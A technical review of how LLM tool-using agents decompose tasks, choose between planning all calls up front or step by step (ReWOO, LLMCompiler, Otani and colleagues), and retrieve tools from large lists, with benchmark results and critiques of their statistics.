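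The percentages are consistent with a test of 150 tasks, which would give each a standard error of about four points. The difference between 51.3% and 52.0% would then be a single task, and the ten-point gap between the last two rows would not be certain either. The evaluation also lacks an important comparison with a plain ReAct agent that is given the tree of categories. If that agent improved just as much, the benefit would come from finding tools more easily and have little to do with decomposition. TaReD's search through the tree also takes extra model calls and time.

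### A million steps without an error

The strongest argument for making subtasks tiny comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The best models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

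Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The program discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words), because such answers tended to result from faulty reasoning. It kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

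Voting is what makes this work. If each answer is right with probability p, and the right answer competes with a single wrong one, then a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each move is correct with probability p = 0.999, a million moves without voting would have practically no chance of all being correct. Voting with k = 3 cuts the error rate per move from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, and the whole run then succeeds about 99.9% of the time. In the actual run, the system made no errors, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

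Small subtasks limit the computation that voting requires. If each move is right with probability p, a call that had to produce m moves would give a correct vote with probability pᵐ. The expected computation for the full task then grows roughly in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.999, this factor is 2.7 for subtasks of a thousand moves and about 22,000 for subtasks of ten thousand.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In the experiment they were not entirely independent, and some moves were much harder for the model than others for no apparent reason. Discarding the suspicious answers helped mainly by removing errors that tended to occur together.

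The bigger restriction is that every prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so no call had to decide what the subtasks were. Each call also needed only the position of the disks and the last move from earlier steps, so the handovers were short and complete. Each move had exactly one right answer, so the program could count votes by checking whether two answers were identical.

An agent with tools rarely has any of these advantages. In the Airbnb question, the hard part may be realising that the nightly price needs multiplying by eight, and two good plans may be worded very differently. Voting also works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model usually leaves out the multiplication, more votes will make that mistake more certain. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insight" (working out how to solve a problem) from "execution", and say that they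 tested only execution. They have since let models propose and vote on the decomposition itself, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They consider it an open question whether important real tasks can be divided this finely.

### The cost of splitting too far

Each extra subtask requires more calls to the model and adds a handover at which information can be lost. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) add in their survey, *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, that the model may lose track of a plan with dozens of subtasks because its input length is limited.

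A finer split can also bring very little benefit. Khot and colleagues compared one prompt for all simple questions with separate prompts for three kinds of question, on a test about invented films and awards. Using separate prompts was only marginally more accurate and meant writing more prompts.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) varied how finely a task was split, using 40 cases of working out value-added tax with five runs each. Accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily as the work was split among more agents, and both intermediate settings scored 83.0%. With so few cases, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. A more informative test added one invented record in the right format. This lowered accuracy in every set-up, most of all in those that split the work furthest, and reversed the ranking of the set-ups. A likely reason is that an agent with a narrow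 job receives the record without the material that would show it to be false.

Subtasks can also fail to match the original question. The Airbnb question is about one particular room, but a planner could turn it into "find the cheapest listing in Maspeth", "read its nightly price" and "multiply by eight". The tools could complete all three subtasks, but the answer would be for the wrong room. An executor that receives only "find the cheapest listing in Maspeth" cannot detect the mistake. Sending the original question with each subtask might allow the executor to catch it, but would make the prompts longer.

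There is no general rule for how large a subtask should be. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) calls this an open question and suggests that the best size may depend on the model's size. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) has the model choose among several ways of decomposing to suit each task, but its experiments involved no tools. ADaPT's results show that the right size changes with the executor. On ALFWorld practice games, an executor with examples of only the most basic skills completed 3.3% of the tasks by itself and 41.7% when ADaPT could split them. Better-prepared executors gained far less from the same planner.

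## Is it better to plan all the calls first or to choose them one at a time?

Once an agent has worked out its subtasks, it can plan step by step, choosing one call at a time as in the ReAct loop, or plan up front, writing the whole sequence or graph of calls before any of them runs, as HuggingGPT does. Most agents plan step by step because developers assume that an agent has to read each result to adapt. Step-by-step planning also takes more compute, because the model has to run again after every call.

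### Two ways of using one policy

Otani and colleagues write both methods as uses of the same policy π. Let q be the question, aᵢ the i-th call and oᵢ its observation. In step-by-step planning, each call depends on everything that has happened so far:

aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

In planning up front, the whole plan of T calls depends only on the question:

(a₁, …, a_T) ~ π(q)

The runtime then carries out the plan without consulting the model. If something triggers replanning after call k, the model rewrites the rest of the plan, and this time it does use the observations:

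(a′ₖ₊₁, a′ₖ₊₂, …) ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

At that moment, both kinds of agent have the same information, but they differ in how often they run the model on it. A step-by-step agent runs the model T times, while an agent that plans up front runs it once, plus once for each replanning.

The trigger therefore matters a lot. It is usually a call that returns an error or nothing, so it misses any mistake that looks like a success. In the Airbnb question, an agent might read the minimum number of nights, 2, instead of the price. A step-by-step agent sees the 2 before it multiplies and may notice that it is too low for a nightly price. With a plan written up front, the runtime goes on to multiply because no call has failed.

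### ReWOO: placeholders for unknown results

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, wanted to avoid the cost of running the model after every call. Their system has three parts:

1. The Planner, a language model, writes a list of calls. Each call stores its result under a label such as `#E1`, which later calls can use like the placeholders in HuggingGPT.
2. The Worker runs the calls in order and fills in the labels.
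3. The Solver, a second call to a language model, reads the question, the plan and all the results, and writes the answer.

With ToolQA's tools, a plan for the Airbnb question could look like this:

```
Plan: Open the listings.
#E1 = LoadDB[airbnb]
Plan: Find the room.
#E2 = FilterDB[NAME=Bright, modern room with panoramic window,
               neighbourhood=Maspeth]
Plan: Read the nightly price.
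#E3 = GetValue[price]
Plan: Multiply by eight nights.
#E4 = Calculate[#E3*8]
```

Here the Planner must write the column names before the first call lists them, so it has to guess them or find them in its prompt.

The saving comes from the way agents send text to the model. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a step-by-step agent has to send the instructions, the examples, the question and all the earlier steps again each time. If the fixed part has F tokens and each step adds s, then k steps need roughly this many input tokens:

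- **step by step:** kF + s·k(k − 1)/2
- **ReWOO:** 2F + ks

With F = 2,000 and s = 200, a five-step task takes 12,000 tokens when the agent chooses calls one at a time and 5,000 with ReWOO. A ten-step task takes 29,000 tokens one call at a time and 6,000 with ReWOO.

On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, ReWOO with GPT-3.5 got 42.4% right and used 1,986 tokens per question, while ReAct got 40.8% right and used 9,795. Across six public test sets, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. Not all of these test sets are good measures of tool use. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 got 80.6% right without tools, compared with 66.6% for ReWOO and 59.4% for ReAct.

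Xu and colleagues were surprised that an agent could do better without reading its results, so they examined 100 HotpotQA failures of each method. ReAct's reasoning went wrong in 76 of them and ReWOO's in 51. ReAct also reached the model's 4,096-token limit in 18 cases, while ReWOO never did. Current models accept far longer inputs, so that part of ReWOO's advantage has probably gone. ReWOO had more failures in which the search found nothing useful (29 against 20) and more in which the model gave a wrong answer despite having the right evidence (11 against 3). Some of its plans relied on unwarranted assumptions, such as that a person's Wikipedia article would give their age.

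Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2%. They count ReWOO's result as robustness, but GPT-3.5 answered 37.8% of the same questions correctly without tools. ReWOO's correct answers presumably came from the model's memory, and the agent would have done much better by ignoring the tool results.

### LLMCompiler: running the calls in parallel

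ReWOO saves tokens, but its calls still wait for one another. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, borrowed a remedy from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions and look for instructions that can run at the same time. Their system, LLMCompiler, handles a question about how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's as follows:

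1. A planner model writes a graph of three tasks: search for Microsoft's value (`$1`), search for Apple's value (`$2`), and a calculation that uses `$1` and `$2`.
2. A "task fetching unit", which is an ordinary program, finds the tasks whose inputs are ready. Here it releases both searches at once.
3. The runtime runs the two searches in parallel.
4. The fetching unit puts the results in place of `$1` and `$2` and releases the calculation.
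5. The system combines the results into an answer, or sends them back to the planner for a new plan.

The planner can also pass on each task as soon as it writes it, so the first searches start before the plan is complete. This made the system up to 1.3 times faster.

The results below are for GPT models. The HotpotQA results cover only questions that compare two things. In the film test, the model picks which of four films most resembles four others. ParallelQA consists of 113 questions that Kim and colleagues wrote.

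| Test | Accuracy, ReAct | Accuracy, LLMCompiler | Time, ReAct | Time, LLMCompiler | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 62.0% | 7.1 s | 4.0 s | 3.4 times |
| Films | 72.5% | 77.1% | 20.5 s | 5.5 s | 6.7 times |
| ParallelQA | 89.1% | 89.4% | 35.9 s | 16.7 s | 4.7 times |

The gains in speed and cost are large, but accuracy rose clearly only on the film test. On the first two tests, Kim and colleagues measured ReAct's accuracy and times with extra instructions not to repeat calls or stop early. Without these instructions, ReAct scored 68.6% on the film test, so adding them closed almost half of the accuracy gap between ReAct and planning first.

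Much of the speedup is also possible without a complete plan. OpenAI had just introduced a feature that lets a model request several independent calls in one response. With it, a GPT model scored 77.0% on the film task in 7.4 seconds, even though it planned only the calls it could make immediately. The difference between this feature and LLMCompiler grows with the length of the longest chain of dependent calls. When that chain has three calls, the feature needs three rounds with the model, while LLMCompiler plans everything in one.

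On WebShop, the simulated shop, LLMCompiler with GPT-4 succeeded in 55.6% of tasks and ReAct in 35.2%. But the two differed not only in planning but also in their tools. LLMCompiler had one that opened every item in the search results, usually ten, while ReAct tended to buy something before looking at enough of them. An agent that chose its calls one at a time might have gained just as much from that tool.

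### A comparison with the same prompts and tools

Otani and colleagues tried to vary only the planning. They used four datasets of questions about knowledge bases, which store facts as links between entities. KQA Pro supplied 929 questions and 27 tools, while GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ together supplied 1,115 questions and shared 7 tools. A fifth test had 1,000 tasks, each made by joining up to five HotpotQA questions. Its two tools, one for searching Wikipedia and one for reasoning, are themselves language models.

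Both agents got the same tool descriptions and the same ten worked examples, chosen for their similarity to the question. The main difference between their initial prompts was the instruction to write either the entire plan or one action at a time. Each agent could make up to 30 tool calls. The one that planned up front could replan when a call failed or returned no valid result, up to eight times.

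The table gives average accuracy over three runs, first for planning up front and then for step-by-step planning. The last column shows how many times more input tokens step-by-step planning used, as a range across the four models.

| Test | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 | 2.7–4.7 |
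| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 | 1.6–3.6 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 | 3.1–3.7 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 | 1.3–3.5 |
| Joined HotpotQA | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 | 1.4–1.9 |

In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the two methods scored within four percentage points of each other. The gap was larger in the other three. With Gemini-3-Flash, planning up front scored 84.5% against 69.1% for step-by-step planning on GrailQA, and 74.9% against 57.7% on GraphQ. With Qwen3-235B on HotpotQA, step-by-step planning did better, scoring 61.5% against 51.7%.

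Otani and colleagues summarise the saving from planning up front as two to three times fewer tokens. It is largest on KQA Pro, where the agent has to send 27 tool descriptions every time. But the saving is in input. Three of the four models wrote more output when they planned up front, and GPT-5-mini wrote less. (Otani and colleagues' figures show that Gemini-3-Flash wrote more output, although they say it wrote less.) Output usually costs more per token. If it costs four times as much as input, GPT-4.1-mini saves 31% of the input tokens on HotpotQA but only 19% of the cost. Many providers also charge less for input that repeats the start of a recent prompt, which helps step-by-step agents most.

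One might expect step-by-step planning to do better on questions that need many dependent calls. Otani and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a right answer, ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds = β₀ + β₁d + β₂b + β₃x + β₄dx + β₅bx + controls

Here d is the depth of the correct call graph and b is its breadth, both in standard deviations from the average. The variable x is 1 for step-by-step planning and 0 for planning up front. The coefficients β₄ and β₅ show whether depth and breadth affect the two methods differently.

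Complex questions were harder for both methods. When GPT-4.1-mini planned up front on KQA Pro, the coefficient for depth (β₁) was −0.646, so each extra standard deviation of depth multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 0.52. That would lower an 80% chance of success to 68%. Of the 24 coefficients that compare the methods, 17 were not statistically significant. Perhaps surprisingly, in six of the other seven, complexity lowered the odds more for step-by-step planning than for planning up front.

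The same regression gives statistical evidence for step-by-step planning, contrary to the claim that there is none. On HotpotQA, β₃ was positive and significant for both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B, which means that step-by-step planning did better on questions of average complexity. This exception matters for agents that do research because HotpotQA is the only one of the five tests in which the agent searches free text.

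### Noisy tools and repeated calls

In the main experiment, the tools accepted inexact names. If an agent requested `employees` but the name in the database was `employee_counts`, the tool looked for the nearest match. Otani and colleagues then switched this matching off and limited the HotpotQA search to one result instead of ten. Most scores fell by similar amounts under both methods. But Gemini-3-Flash lost 19.0 points on HotpotQA when it planned step by step and 6.5 when it planned up front, while GPT-5-mini gained 1.4 points step by step and lost 6.7 up front.

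This tests failures that the runtime can detect, since the change usually produced an empty result, which triggers replanning. It doesn't test results that are wrong but plausible, such as the 2 in the Airbnb example, and reading every observation should help most with those.

Gemini-3-Flash did badly when it planned step by step, largely because it repeated calls. On GrailQA, it made the same call with the same arguments at least twice in 29.3% of tasks when it planned step by step, compared with 1.9% when it planned up front. On HotpotQA with a single search result, the rates were 66.9% and 13.9%. In one case, it was looking for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger, but the search kept returning a Richard Schlesinger. The step-by-step agent went back to queries that had already failed, while the agent that planned up front rewrote its plan and tried more specific queries.

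Otani and colleagues suggest that writing a complete new plan makes the model reconsider its strategy. A simpler possible explanation is that their prompt for a new plan includes an instruction not to repeat any earlier call, which the step-by-step agent never gets. Kim and colleagues' experience with ReAct suggests that such an instruction could close part of the gap. Repetition also doesn't always lower accuracy. GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of HotpotQA tasks when it chose them one at a time and in 6.3% when it planned them all first, but its scores were almost equal.

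The way the agents made their calls may have contributed too. Otani and colleagues had the models write calls as plain structured text because the model providers' native tool-calling interfaces don't support complete plans. Most step-by-step agents in use rely on those interfaces, and providers train their models to work with them. In the Schlesinger case, Gemini's reasoning starts afresh at almost every step, as if its earlier reasoning were unavailable. A native interface that passes earlier reasoning back to the model might prevent that.

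### How far the result carries

The questions suited planning up front. Each knowledge-base question has a known program that produces the answer. Otani and colleagues kept only those HotpotQA follow-up questions in which each step leads to a single entity, rather than first producing a list such as all the players in a team. The ten worked examples also showed the model plans for similar questions. Planning further ahead may be harder without such help. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model made more mistakes when it had to predict the next three steps instead of one, even when it was given the results of earlier calls.

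The ability to replan also matters. Otani and colleagues point out that many earlier studies compared step-by-step agents with fixed plans, and so confused planning early with never correcting the plan. *AEROS* (2026) compares a fixed plan with replanning after each step, using a simulated robot whose alignment goes wrong 30% of the time. The robot succeeded in 70 of 100 trials with the fixed plan, which is what one would expect if every such fault ruined the run, and in all 100 with replanning.

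Finally, a plan saves tokens only if the model then runs less often. If the model still decides every call, the plan only makes the prompt longer. In *The Default Trap* (2026), adding a plan to the prompt of an agent on airline tasks increased its token use by about 50%. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), a separate planning step for a robot arm took extra time and brought no improvement.

### A planner trained to write graphs

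All the planners so far were general models following a prompt. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ReAct*, trained small models specifically to write graphs of calls. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3, generate workflows, turn each one into a request, and then plan that request again from scratch to obtain the reference graph. Their planners, versions of Qwen3, first learned to imitate 3,000 such graphs and then practised by trial and error for a reward:

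- −10 if the plan is badly formatted or contains a cycle
- −2 if some calls are not connected to the rest
- otherwise 5 times the F1 score for the links between tools, plus 5 if the whole graph is correct

The largest planner, with 8 billion parameters, got 80.3% of the easy graphs exactly right, compared with 63.5% for GPT-4o. On the hard graphs, it got 31.9% and GPT-4o got 9.8%. The test graphs came from the same process as the training data, which gives the trained planner an advantage.

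Wei and colleagues then ran complete tasks from StableToolBench, a test with simulated online services. Their planner wrote the graph and GPT-4o executed it.

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| LLMCompiler with ToolLLaMA | 36.2% |
| GPT-4, ReAct | 48.2% |
| Trained planner with GPT-4o as executor | 59.8% |
| GPT-3.5, tree search | 66.7% |
| GPT-4, tree search | 70.3% |

A small planner beat GPT-4 with ReAct, but GPT-4o handled everything except the planning, and none of the rival systems used GPT-4o. The comparison therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that good planning can matter more than the model's raw ability. Like ReAct, the tree search in the last two rows chooses its calls one at a time, but it can go back and try another branch after a failure. With tree search, even the much weaker GPT-3.5 beat the trained planner.

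The planner's main advantage is that it needed fewer rounds of inference, averaging 2.29 per task, while GPT-4's tree search needed between 6 and 18, depending on the type of task. But the planner couldn't replan, so a bad graph made the task fail. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that DTA-Llama, a rival system that works in several rounds, reports a higher success rate because it can correct its errors along the way.

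### Fixed and changing plans on websites

Websites are less predictable than databases, because an agent often can't know what a page contains before opening it. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) compared plans on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. They first ran an agent without a plan on 381 tasks, five times with each of five models, and kept the 158 on which all 25 attempts failed.

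Zambrano and colleagues compared a fixed plan, written by a planner that saw only the task and a screenshot of the first page, with a single agent that wrote a new plan at every step. They ran each set-up five times and split the success rate into two factors: the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once, and the share of runs that succeeded on those tasks. The table shows both factors and their product for set-ups in which one model did all the work.

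| Model | New plan at every step | Fixed list of subgoals | Fixed plan as a narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% × 42% = 2.1% | 5.1% × 42% = 2.1% | 5.1% × 75% = 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 5.1% × 55% = 2.8% | 2.5% × 85% = 2.1% | 3.8% × 63% = 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.5% × 39% = 3.7% | 5.7% × 53% = 3.0% | 7.6% × 73% = 5.5% |

Zambrano and colleagues emphasise that fixed plans gave more consistent results. They found that agents that kept rewriting their plans often repeated themselves or marked subtasks as complete too early. But when both plans were lists of subgoals, the changing plan did as well as the fixed one or slightly better overall. For two of the three models, writing the fixed plan as a narrative made a bigger difference than whether the plan could change.

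These numbers are very small, since 5.1% of 158 tasks is eight. Some of the successes may also be due to luck. If an agent without a plan solves a task 2% of the time, it has a 60% chance of failing all 25 attempts and a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five new ones. Zambrano and colleagues attribute every success to planning, but they didn't run the agent without a plan another five times to check. Luck can't easily explain all the successes, though, because an agent with a 2% success rate on a task would rarely solve it in two runs out of five.

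The study compares two kinds of guidance for a step-by-step agent, so it also doesn't test planning up front in Otani and colleagues' sense. The plans are prose, and in every set-up the model still looks at the page before it chooses each click.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) suggests that a plan made from a website's first page may not be enough. After agents explored the site and rewrote their plans once, they completed more of their subgoals, even though the new plans were less like human ones.

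### When the next query depends on the last result

A placeholder can stand for an unknown value, but not for an unknown next step. Suppose somebody wants the opening hours of a small museum and remembers only that a retired teacher founded it in an old railway station. A planner could write two calls:

```
#E1 = Search[museum in old railway station, founded by retired teacher]
#E2 = Search[opening hours of #E1]
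```

This works if the first search returns one museum. If it returns five museums in old stations, the agent has to find out who founded each one. If it returns an old newspaper report that the collection is moving to a library, the next query should be about the library. In both cases the first search returned text, so it didn't fail, nothing triggers replanning, and the second search runs with a useless query. A step-by-step agent reads the first result and can match the next query to it.

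The number of cases in a plan that covers every outcome grows quickly with the number of calls. If each search can have three kinds of result, a chain of four searches has 3⁴ = 81 possible outcomes. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem in ALFWorld, where an agent has to find a vase and put it in a safe. The room has 26 other places where the vase could be, and a plan written in advance has to include all of them. An agent that looks in one place at a time can stop when it finds the vase, after 13 or 14 attempts on average if every place is equally likely.

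Difficult web research is often hard to plan in advance. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traces about 78% of the failures on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, to the stage at which the agent is still looking for a promising direction. It also measures how much the search queries overlap between five independent runs on the same question. The overlap between two runs is the number of queries they share divided by the number of distinct queries they make in total. On BrowseComp, it fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third, while on GAIA and on FRAMES, another set of questions, it was still above 0.54. If runs of the same agent share so few queries by the third round, a planner is unlikely to guess the right ones before the first search.

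Sometimes the agent doesn't know its tools in advance. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), it has to find them through search requests as it works, so it can't write a call to a tool until it has seen the tool's schema.

An agent can also plan only the calls it can already specify, then plan again once it has the results. Kim and colleagues did this for the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. LLMCompiler planned one round at a time, and in each round it proposed partial solutions, rated them and kept the best. With GPT-4 it solved 75% of the puzzles in 84 seconds each, while the same kind of search without parallel calls solved 74% in 241 seconds each. In the museum example, the agent could search step by step until it knows the name and then plan the remaining calls together. According to Otani and colleagues, developers of such mixed systems still have little more than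 rules of thumb for deciding when to switch.

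## How does an agent pick the right tool at each step?

Whether an agent plans early or late, it has to choose a tool for every call, which amounts to picking from a list. ToolQA's list has only 13 tools, but an agent connected to a company's software may have hundreds. Developers can show the model the whole list, search it for a few candidates, have the model choose an application before a tool, or predict the tool from earlier runs. (They can also shorten the list by changing the tools themselves.)

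### What makes the choice hard

Choosing the right tool is hard when many tools have similar names or descriptions. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists wrong tools and wrong arguments as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Programs that search for tools have the same problem. The search system in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) confused tools for reading, writing, copying and moving files because their descriptions were similar.

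Long tool lists also fill the prompt. In an example from Anthropic, the schemas for 58 tools from five common services take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent has done anything. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 of them.

Finally, some tools work only after others have run. Users rarely mention preparatory steps such as logging in, so the agent may be unable to tell from the wording of a request that it needs tools for them.

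### Showing the model every schema

The simplest method is to put every tool's schema in the prompt, so that the right tool is always on the list. This is often possible even with large collections. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, counted 64,874 tokens for all of AppWorld's tools, which fits in the context windows of current models. But the agent sends the list again with every model call, so ten calls would take about 650,000 input tokens.

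A complete list of tools doesn't guarantee a good choice either, as Mao and colleagues' results on AppWorld showed. Anthropic recommends loading all the tools if there are fewer than 10, or if every request uses all of them.

### Retrieving candidates for each subtask

With a longer list, a search program called a retriever can narrow the choice:

1. The model writes a subtask.
2. The retriever scores every tool's description against the subtask.
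3. It passes on the K tools with the highest scores.
4. The model reads only their schemas and picks one.

If no tool scores high enough, the agent can split the subtask further and search again.

Retrievers score tools in two main ways. BM25, a standard formula, adds up the words that the subtask and the description share, giving rare words more weight. An embedding model instead turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector) that reflects its meaning. The retriever then compares the subtask's vector s with the tool's vector t:

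similarity = (s · t) / (‖s‖ ‖t‖)

Semantic search gives a score close to 1 if a request and a tool description have similar meanings. In *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), BM25, which matches keywords, found nothing for a request about Slack because no description contained that word. Combining BM25 with semantic search found the tool for Teams, the messaging program the organisation used instead.

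*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, ToolRet, combines more than 30 datasets into 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools. The best embedding model scored 33.8 out of 100 on nDCG@10, a measure that rewards putting the right tools near the top of the first ten results. It found every needed tool within those ten results for only 32.1% of requests. These scores may be somewhat too low, because ToolRet can count a suitable tool as wrong if it comes from a different dataset.

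Finding the right tool is probably hard partly because requests and tool descriptions often share few words. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o add a sentence to each request about the kind of tool to look for. BM25, a search method that matches words, then found all the needed tools for 39.0% of requests, up from 22.2%. But GPT-4o wrote these sentences to fit the right tools, so the gain shows how much a good description could help, and an agent working by itself may gain less.

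Agents also complete fewer tasks when retrieval is poor. On one part of ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that use online services, GPT-3.5 completed 50.6% of tasks with retrieved tools, 11.4 points less than with the tools the benchmark supplies. Retrievers trained on over 200,000 examples raised completion by 10–20%.

### A decomposition error that looks like a selection error

Suppose the agent in the Airbnb example has found the room and needs its nightly price, but writes the vague subtask "find the cost of the stay". A simple retriever counts the words each tool shares with the subtask, ignoring common ones such as "the", and returns the two tools that share the most. All the tools below except `GetValue` are made up.

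| Tool | Description | Words shared with "find the cost of the stay" | Words shared with "read the price column of the current table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GetBookingCost` | Returns the cost of a stay from its booking number. | 2 | 0 |
| `SplitCost` | Divides the cost of a stay among several guests. | 2 | 0 |
| `GetValue` | Returns the values in one column of the current table. | 0 | 3 |

With the vague subtask, the model can choose only between `GetBookingCost` and `SplitCost`. It picks `GetBookingCost` and then has to find or invent a booking number. A test of tool selection would record a wrong tool, but the mistake was in the wording of the subtask, which left `GetValue` off the model's list.

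A developer can find the cause of a wrong tool choice by changing one thing at a time. If rewording the subtask more clearly leads the same retriever and model to `GetValue`, the original wording caused the error. If the model still picks the wrong tool when `GetValue` is on the list, it has made a selection error.

Embeddings make exact wording less important, but they can't supply missing information. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* gives the example of "Help me with my project", which could require GitHub, file or database tools. Similarly, to write the clearer subtask in the table, the planner needs the information that the prices are in a column.

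### A small model trained to plan and select

Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained small models to write subtasks that a retriever can use. Their workflow has three stages:

1. **Plan:** the model splits the request into subtasks.
2. **Retrieve:** BM25 scores all the tools against each subtask and keeps up to 15 that reach a minimum score.
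3. **Select:** the same model, with a different prompt, picks one tool for each subtask.

If no tool reaches the minimum score, the program skips the subtask. If a subtask is badly worded, the program may therefore leave out a tool without reporting an error.

The training data came from 21,361 ToolBench requests with 1,419 tools. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, wrote examples of plans and choices with short explanations. Versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate these examples, then practised by trial and error. In the selection stage, the model got a reward of 1 for picking exactly the right tool and 0 otherwise. The reward for planning depended on how well the subtasks worked as search queries. For a request that needs N tools:

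- **precision** = subtasks that found a needed tool / all subtasks
- **recall** = (1/N) × the sum of 1/rank over the tools found
- **reward** = the F1 score of this precision and recall

Suppose a request needs two tools and the model writes three subtasks. The first subtask retrieves one tool at rank 1, the second retrieves the other at rank 4, and the third retrieves neither. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625, and the reward is about 0.65. If better wording moves the second tool to rank 1, the reward rises to 0.8. The training therefore discourages vague subtasks like the one in the Airbnb example.

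The table shows how often each system chose the right set of tools, with none missing or extra. Maverick worked without a separate plan, writing up to six search queries as it reasoned.

| Test | Tools to search | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Maverick, own searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 (used for training) | 1,419 | 20.5% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
| ToolBench G2 | 11,474 | 11.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
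| Gorilla | 43–907 | 8.0% | 29.9% | 15.9% |
| CRAFT | 180–525 | 53.4% | 69.0% | 41.0% |
| TaskBench | 23–40 | 55.3% | 72.8% | 80.6% |

The training carried over to tools the model had never seen. Only about 9% of the G2 tools also appear in G3, and Gorilla and CRAFT come from entirely different collections. But requests in Gorilla and CRAFT need just one tool each, so they test selection without planning. Maverick did better on TaskBench, which tests both. Zhou and colleagues conclude that planning requires some knowledge of the domain, though Maverick's lead was only eight of the 103 requests tested.

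Maverick scored 10.1% on G3 with the three-stage workflow, compared with 28.4% when it could reword its query and search again for each subtask. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the prompt for repeated searching contained worked examples. Still, a workflow that moves from planning to retrieval without going back gives the model no chance to correct a bad query.

The trained model's success rate fell by about 13 percentage points when its selection stage was replaced with a fixed rule that took BM25's top result for each subtask. Longer candidate lists improved results up to 20 tools but not beyond, probably because the extra tools distracted the model.

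Decomposition can also drop details that the selection stage needs. In the basic workflow, that stage receives only the subtask and the candidate tools. Zhou and colleagues' prompt has an optional first line that repeats the user's whole request, which can restore the missing details. If a user wants news in Chinese and the subtask is only "search the news", this line would let the model choose a search tool with a language setting. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much the line helps. The retriever still receives only the subtask, so the line can't help if the retriever has already missed the right tool, as in the Airbnb example.

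The workflow assumes that no subtask needs another's output, and the agent never runs the tools it selects. Zhou and colleagues also removed tools from the ToolBench answers if the request itself gave no reason to choose them. The results therefore provide little evidence about logins and other preparatory steps.

### When a request needs several tools

Zhang tested these harder cases with 345 AppWorld requests, which needed a median of six tools. Zhang measured completeness, the share of requests for which the search returned every needed tool. Returning every tool is much harder than returning most of them. A retriever that finds each tool 60% of the time, independently of the others, finds all six only 4.7% of the time.

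The table shows the results when each method could return up to 16 tools. COLT is a retriever that learns which tools belong together, in this case from 90 labelled requests.

| Method | Model calls per request | Needed tools found | Complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding search for the whole request | 0 | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| One embedding search per subtask | 1 | 41.7% | 3.5% |
| Application first, then tool (MCP-Zero) | 1 | 23.4% | 0.0% |
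| Model browses the applications (AnyTool) | 31 (median) | 75.7% | 30.1% |
| Trained retriever (COLT) | 0 | 70.2% | 32.8% |

Searching once per subtask more than doubled the share of tools found, but hardly increased the number of complete sets. All five methods did better on MCP-Bench, where they found complete sets 24.3% to 58.3% of the time, and COLT again did best.

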